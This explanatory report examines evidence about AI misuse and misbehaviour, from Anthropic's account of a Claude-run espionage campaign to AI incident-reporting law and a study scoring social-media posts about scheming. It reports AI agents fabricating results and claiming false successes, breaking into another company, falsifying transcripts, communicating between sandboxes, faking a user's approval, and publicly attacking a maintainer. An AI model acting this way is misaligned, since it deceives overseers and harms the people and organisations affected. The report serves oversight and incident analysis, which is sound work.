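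Anthropic had overstated Claude's abilities before. According to The Stack, Jason Clinton, then the company's chief information security officer, wrote in 2024 that its Opus model could find complex security flaws in code. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the repair in Clinton's example. This is a good reason to be cautious about the 80–90% figure, which also concerns what Claude can do. It is less relevant to whether someone used Claude accounts to attack other organisations, because Anthropic could see that in its logs.

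### How much of the work Claude did

In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much out of a model that frustrated everyone else. But researchers at New York University had already used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop. The intrusion at Hugging Face later showed that AI agents could break into a company, though those agents used newer models. Claude plausibly did much of the work, then, but it's unclear what the 80–90% figure measures.

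The figure covers the work of carrying out the attacks. Before that, people had to build the software that gave Claude its tasks and connected it to other tools, which Klein called the hardest part of the system. If, for example, people spent 200 hours building the software and the attacks then took 100 hours, of which Claude did 85, Claude would have done 85% of the work on the attacks but only about 28% of the work on the whole project (85 ÷ 300).

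Anthropic also sees only the work that passes through Claude. If the operators used another company's model or did some tasks by hand, Anthropic's logs would not include that work, and Claude's share would look larger than it was.

The report's own examples do not clear this up. In one, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. If the shorter times go together and the longer times go together, people did about 3 to 5% of the work by time, less than the 10 to 20% Anthropic gives for the campaign. Either Anthropic measured something other than time or the examples were not typical.

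Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the output was. Defenders would learn more from those answers than from a single percentage.

Klein and Graham also estimated that the operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. If that is right, a group can attack many more organisations with the same staff. Ars Technica questioned how useful this was when so few attacks succeeded, and whether more traditional methods would have done better. Judging from the low success rate whether Claude helped would require figures for a similar campaign run by people.

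### Blaming China

Graham told Congress that Anthropic based its attribution on the network the group used to hide its location, the targets it chose, and its working habits. Its members kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese holidays. Klein added that they did not work at weekends and that the network and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups. He said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

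The working hours are weak evidence by themselves, because several other countries share China's time zone and a careful group could imitate its schedule. The overlap with earlier groups could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders would need the technical details to judge it. China denied involvement, according to The Express Tribune. A government would probably do so whether or not it was responsible, so the denial is little evidence either way.

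Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. This explanation fits poorly with their efforts to hide their network and deceive the model. Graham's simpler explanation is that they probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at long tasks.

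A company can ban an account without knowing who controls it, but a government needs much better evidence to punish another state. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner cited the attack as a reason not to sell advanced computer chips to China. Graham also argued for restricting chip exports, a policy that would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He testified under oath, which made lying riskier for him but did not rule out honest mistakes in the company's analysis.

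### Repetition and confirmation

Many people have since repeated Anthropic's account without adding evidence of their own. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) relied on Anthropic's report in its letter inviting the company to testify. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, follows the same account but describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, accepted the campaign as real and thought AI let attackers work faster and at larger scale.

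Some details changed in the retelling. Graham's written testimony describes the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Michael Coates, an investor and former Twitter security chief who testified at the same hearing, placed them "across the United States". Lee wrote of about 30 US targets in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*. Some of the global companies may have been American, but Anthropic had described targets in several countries. These accounts all go back to one source, so they do not corroborate one another.

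Evidence from other firms makes Anthropic's report more plausible but does not confirm it, because the evidence concerns other attacks. Royal Hansen, a Google security executive, told the hearing that Google had found attackers using malware that calls on AI models while it runs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include suspected Russian espionage against Ukrainian targets, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic said AI had carried out or coordinated attacks in most of these operations. They make the 2025 campaign look less unusual, but the evidence again comes from Anthropic's own logs. No government or victim appears to have publicly confirmed the 2025 campaign.

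### Claude's false reports to the hackers

Claude was also a frontline reporter, because it operated the hacking tools and reported its results to the group. Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. Graham testified that it sometimes reported success when it had failed.

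The hackers therefore had to check its claims. Klein said that Claude listed the systems it had found, then waited for a person to review the list before going further. Anthropic wrote in its summary post that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

Coates gave the hearing a figure that suggests why such reviews were necessary. In a Stanford University study released that month, an AI agent searched a live network for security flaws. It outperformed nine out of ten professional testers and had an "82 percent valid vulnerability discovery rate". If this means that 82% of the flaws it reported were real, nearly one report in five was false. Suppose an attack depends on five findings in a row, each with an independent 82% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is:

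0.82⁵ ≈ 0.37, or 37%

A person who checks each finding before the agent continues can stop one false report from ruining the later steps.

The 82% comes from one agent in one test and does not show how often the agent missed a real flaw or wrongly reported that it had failed. Anthropic gave no error rate for Claude. The rate at which OpenAI's agents falsified transcripts in 2026 can't substitute for one, because it measures altered records, not mistaken claims. To measure how accurately an agent reports on its own work, a tester has to compare each claim of success or failure with an independent record of the outcome.

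Some claims are easy to check. Trying to log in shows whether a password works, and a web search may show that a supposed secret is public. An agent's report that a system has no flaws is much harder to check, because the tester would have to search the system again by another method.

Anthropic's investigators had the same difficulty as the hackers, since the company's logs included Claude's false claims of success. Counting those claims would have exaggerated the number of break-ins. Anthropic says its investigation "validated" the handful it reported, but does not say how. The best evidence would have been the victims' records or responses from the attacked systems, because Claude did not write them. Anthropic also used Claude extensively to analyse the data. This may have been the only practical way to sort so much material, but Claude could have repeated its earlier mistakes. Anthropic's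 report does not explain how staff checked its analysis.

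## Reporting rules and incident databases for AI

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in 2026 that they could still decide whether to report a breach by their agents. By then, the European Union and California required AI companies to report some incidents, and New York's reporting law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anyone writing such a rule has to decide how sure a company must be before it has to report. Requiring proof will make most reports arrive too late to prevent further harm, but accepting any suspicion may produce more reports than anyone can read. Medicines regulators have accepted reports based on suspicion for more than sixty years.

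### Suspected side effects of medicines

Britain started the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Doctors, pharmacists and patients use it to report side effects to the medicines regulator, and they need only suspect that a medicine was responsible. By international convention, a report is valid if it has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect medicine and a suspected reaction. The regulator asks for every suspected reaction to new medicines, which it knows least about, but for older ones taken by adults it mainly wants the serious cases.

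Assessors judge the cause afterwards. They use a scale from the World Health Organization's monitoring centre to grade the link between drug and reaction as certain, probable, possible or unlikely, with two further grades for reports that lack information. They consider whether the timing fits, whether an illness or another drug could explain the symptom, and whether the symptom faded when the patient stopped the medicine and came back when they took it again. Giving the medicine again tests whether the reaction can be reproduced, but doctors often can't try it because it might harm the patient, so many reports never get beyond "possible".

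Regulators can still learn from those reports by looking for patterns. Suppose a regulator has 40 reports about a new drug, of which eight mention liver damage, and 2,000 reports about all other drugs, of which 100 do:

- New drug: 8 ÷ 40 = 20%
- Other drugs: 100 ÷ 2,000 = 5%
- Ratio: 20% ÷ 5% = 4

If the new drug were like the others, about two of its 40 reports would mention liver damage, rather than eight. A common rule of thumb calls for a closer look when there are at least three cases, the ratio of actual to expected reports is at least 2, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Nobody has to confirm any of the eight cases first. But the ratio compares reports, not patients, so it does not show how many people the drug has harmed, and a newspaper story about liver damage could produce the same pattern.

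*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) cites the Yellow Card as a precedent for collecting reports about AI that nobody can fully verify. An AI regulator could use the same calculation to check whether users of one agent report deleted files more often than users of other agents. The regulator would need the reports in one place, with each symptom labelled consistently.

### The EU's rule for high-risk systems

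Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the Act's term for developers, to report any serious incident involving a "high-risk" system, such as one that sorts job applications or helps dispatch ambulances. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

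The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with recent changes marked. Under the Act, a provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, where suspecting a link is enough, and two days for infrastructure disruptions and for certain infringements that affect people in several countries. A provider can send an incomplete report by the deadline and finish it later.

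The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* explains "likely" clumsily, but it appears to treat a malfunction as a likely cause of harm if the harm would probably not have happened without it. That is a much higher standard than suspicion. In the infusion pump example, the first ward's complaint justified a precaution at a probability of only 11%. If "likely" means more than 50%, that complaint would not require a report. If two companies had built products on the same AI model and each received one such complaint, neither would have to report it, so the authority could not combine the two complaints.

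The draft handles doubt about the harm better. A provider that does not know after two days whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible should send a first report anyway.

Another part of the draft excludes incidents caused by users' wrong or unexpected actions. No developer can foresee everything, but this exclusion gives the company that decides whether to report a reason to blame the user. A manufacturer might well have called the Therac-25 operator's fast typing at Tyler an unexpected user error. (The Act itself leaves injuries from medical devices to the EU's separate rules for such devices.)

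Providers must also tell the authorities before changing a system in a way that could hide the cause of an incident. The European Commission counts software updates, configuration changes and log file edits among these changes. A rollback also changes the configuration, but it may be the best interim precaution. A provider can avoid this conflict by saving the faulty version and its logs, sending a short first report, and then rolling back.

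Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes each incident arises from one system and one event. Their example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and pushed prices up without agreement between sellers. In such a case, each provider could honestly say that its own system had worked as intended.

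### Which EU duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national arrangements for supervision were late, which made compliance harder than expected. The amended Act does not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73 by name, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, so it has little effect until the law classifies some systems as high-risk. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same two dates for the reporting duty. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the draft guidance, had given August 2026 as the starting date.

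Some systems may be exempt from the duty for longer, because the rules cover a system already on the market when they begin to apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. Latvijas Banka still listed the Commission's guidance as a draft in August 2026, a year after the Act's deadline for issuing it.

A separate duty already covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2025 their developers have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which also accepts a reasonably likely causal link. The code sets these limits for the first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

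- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The developer then updates an unresolved report at least every four weeks.

OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July 2026, so a five-day reporting limit would have run out on 25 July. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, say that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. They argue that the Act required OpenAI to report it but might not require reports of future incidents. One possible gap is that the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer whose unreleased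 model broke into another company's systems during a test might argue that it did not have to report the intrusion.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the law's four categories, which in plain terms are:

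1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and this materially increases catastrophic risk.

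The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not set a lower standard for a suspected incident, though a developer can amend its report as it learns more.

Even a confirmed event can be hard to classify. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone, so the break-in would not count as a loss of control under the third category. The outside investigators found that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, which might fall under the fourth category. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests might not apply. But OpenAI could argue that the falsified passages had not materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,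 or over $1 billion in damage.

Members of the public can also report incidents in California. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. It can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. SB 53 doesn't give the office power to stop a company from running a model while the office checks a report. The law separately protects employees who work on these risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities create a specific and substantial danger. An employee can therefore raise a concern on weaker evidence than the developer's reporting duty seems to require.

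New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident to the state. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 counted the 72 hours from when the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, her office described the limit as 72 hours from "determining" that one had occurred. Under the second wording, a developer could delay its report by taking longer to decide whether an incident had occurred.

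EU authorities have stronger powers, and the evidence they need depends on which power they use. According to Osborne Clarke's text, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the evaluation finds that the system breaks the rules, the authority can order the company to correct or withdraw it. During a trial in real-world conditions, an authority can suspend testing as an interim precaution after the provider or any third party reports a serious incident.

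| Rule | Who reports | How sure they must be | Deadline | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow Card, medicines | Patients and health workers may; drug companies must | Suspicion | 15 days for companies' serious cases | Since 1964 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider, or the AI operator if it can't reach the provider | Link reasonably likely; suspicion after a death | 2, 10 or 15 days | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
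| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Developer | Link reasonably likely, under the code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, under the code | Since August 2025 |
| California | Frontier developers must; the public may | Developer has discovered the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Since January 2026 |
| New York | Developers of frontier models | Developer has determined that one occurred, as the governor's office put it | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

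The AI rules can apply while there is some doubt about the cause, but they mostly apply only after serious harm. When OpenAI's staff confirmed on 27 June 2026 that its agents were communicating between sandboxes, nobody outside had yet noticed any harm. The EU's definition would therefore probably not have required a report, and California's would have required one only if the behaviour fell into the fourth category. Pilots routinely send NASA accounts of events that harmed nobody, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

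### What reaches an incident database

Public databases accept weaker evidence than the laws do. The AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from anyone, records "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that led to harm. The AIAAIC Repository includes events that could cause harm, provided they have become public. The number of incidents in a database depends partly on how it defines an incident, so comparing the counts in two databases may show little about AI.

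Many incidents never reach any of these collections. Someone has to notice the harm, which is difficult when it is spread across many people. When a biased program rejects a job applicant, the applicant sees one rejection that looks like any other. Whoever notices the harm must then suspect that AI was involved and tell someone. If the database relies on news stories, a journalist must also find the case interesting, which favours deaths and strange behaviour over technical failures. Finally, an editor has to decide whether the case fits the database's definition of an incident.

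Automated monitoring removes only some of these obstacles. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that investigated only automated alerts could have missed more than a third of the incidents.

A database entry should also show which parts are uncertain. One classification scheme used in the AI Incident Database labels each technical cause as "known" or "potential". A report form could have the reporter mark every item as known, estimated or unknown. OpenAI's first notice about the Medicare portal could have listed the unauthorised access as known, its starting date as known or estimated, and access to patient records as unknown. The Australian authorities could then have begun with the items marked unknown.

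The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes because people may reasonably classify the same incident differently, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. This makes the calculation from the Yellow Card example unreliable. If editors have labelled half of one agent's entries for deleted files and nearly all of another's, the ratio between the two agents will mostly reflect that difference in labelling.

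### Scoring public posts about scheming

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to find incidents without waiting for journalists or formal reports. They looked for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer or user did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring an instruction to stop. They collected 3,391,950 posts from the social network X, dated 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat.

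A cheap AI model first discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post and its screenshots and scored it from 0 to 9. The researchers kept posts that scored 5 or higher. A score of 5 required clear evidence of the behaviour and meant that scheming or something related to it was a better explanation than an ordinary mistake. A post could still score 5 if the evidence was partial, the behaviour minor or its credibility in some doubt. The researchers instructed the model to choose the lower score when unsure. This left 895 posts, which came to 698 incidents after the researchers merged posts about the same event.

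The highest score, 8, went to an incident involving an agent that had proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for such an attack. Most other incidents had far less independent support.

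The total depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. A cut-off of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a cut-off of 7 would have left 30.

To check the scoring, two experts graded 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Claude's agreement with the experts' combined score was 0.77, which the researchers describe as exceeding the agreement between humans. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because a combined score is easier to match when some of each expert's errors average out. Agreement also doesn't prove that the scores are right, since the model and both experts saw the same post and a good fake could fool all three.

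Fifty-two posts are also too few to reveal a small error rate, which matters because the model read 183,420. If it wrongly passed one post in 1,000, it would let through about 183, or about a fifth of the 895 that remained.

The upward trend is more reliable than the total count. Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of only 1.7. If the scoring model had wrongly passed a constant share of those posts, its errors would also have grown by a factor of about 1.7. The researchers say that agents may be misbehaving more, that more people may be using them, or that people may be posting better evidence. Separating these explanations would require knowing how many tasks agents performed each month, which can't be determined from X posts.

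Calling an agent's behavior "scheming" also makes a claim about its cause. A post may prove that an agent deleted files after its user told it not to, without showing whether it pursued a hidden goal or lost track of the instruction. In several of the posts, the agent "admitted" its motive when the user confronted it. These confessions are weak evidence, because a model that tends to agree with its user may accept a false accusation.

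### Records that can confirm a failure later

In one incident, Claude reportedly wrote a message approving the release of a website as if the user had sent it, released the site, and then insisted that the approval had come from the user. A screenshot cannot settle who wrote the message, but a log that recorded the sender of each message would. In another incident, Claude said twice that it had saved files when it had not. The computer's file records could confirm this without relying on Claude or the user.

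To confirm an agent's failure, an investigator needs the instructions it received, each tool it used and what the tool returned, and any changes to its permissions. The log should also record the exact model version and settings. Anthropic made three harmful changes to Claude Code in six weeks, so a transcript without those details might not show which one caused a failure. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend recording the organisation's decisions, such as design changes after release and who approved them. They warn that current memory systems for agents may not preserve enough to trace an incident, and that an AI operator may be unable to see everything users gave the model.

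Software that the agent cannot alter should write the log, and the records have to be kept for longer than it takes to report an incident. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare access 12 weeks after it happened, by which time a company that deleted logs after 30 days would have had none left to examine. The AI Act will require companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but the EU postponed that duty along with the others.

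Storing agents' logs for a long time creates a privacy problem, because the logs contain people's conversations and files. Removing names only partly solves this, because researchers have shown that they can sometimes identify people in supposedly anonymous data. A company could keep the record of agents' actions longer than the text of conversations, limit who can read either, and stop deleting any of a session's data as soon as someone reports a problem with it.

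### Objections to accepting unconfirmed reports

Weak reports could overwhelm the people who read them. The European Commission's draft would limit reports about fundamental rights to large-scale, significant breaches so that authorities do not receive information that needs no action. But recording a report takes little work, and software can group and rank reports before anyone reads them. The first screening in the scheming study removed 94.6% of the posts. Staff should still read a random sample of what the software rejects. If they found no real incidents in a sample of 300, real incidents would probably make up less than 1% of the rejected posts, though 1% of the 3.2 million posts in the study would still be about 32,000. For this reason, the researchers told the screening model to let doubtful posts through.

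Some reports will be malicious. A competitor could organise a hundred complaints, and anyone can fake a screenshot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that some fakes may have got through their filters. A receiver can ask for something harder to forge, such as a session ID or a link to the chat on the developer's website. Five session IDs from one Claude Code user were enough to overturn Anthropic's first diagnosis. If reporters also give their names in confidence, as pilots do to NASA, staff can ask them questions and check whether a hundred complaints came from a hundred people.

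Companies may also fear that a report will look like an admission of guilt in court. Lawmakers can address this in the rules, as US medical device rules do by stating that a manufacturer's report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the injury. A form that lets a company mark the cause as unknown has a similar effect, because the company does not have to claim more than it knows. The protection should cover only the act of reporting, or a company could escape responsibility for the harm by reporting it quickly. The law should also penalize companies that fail to report, as it does in California, where a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

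Trade secrets are a better reason for keeping parts of a report confidential than for not sending it. The AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential business information, including source code, but still allows them to issue warnings. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish anonymous summaries each year. This secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's account, and an annual summary comes too late to help another company with the same fault. An authority could instead publish the symptom, the affected version and any recommended precaution promptly.
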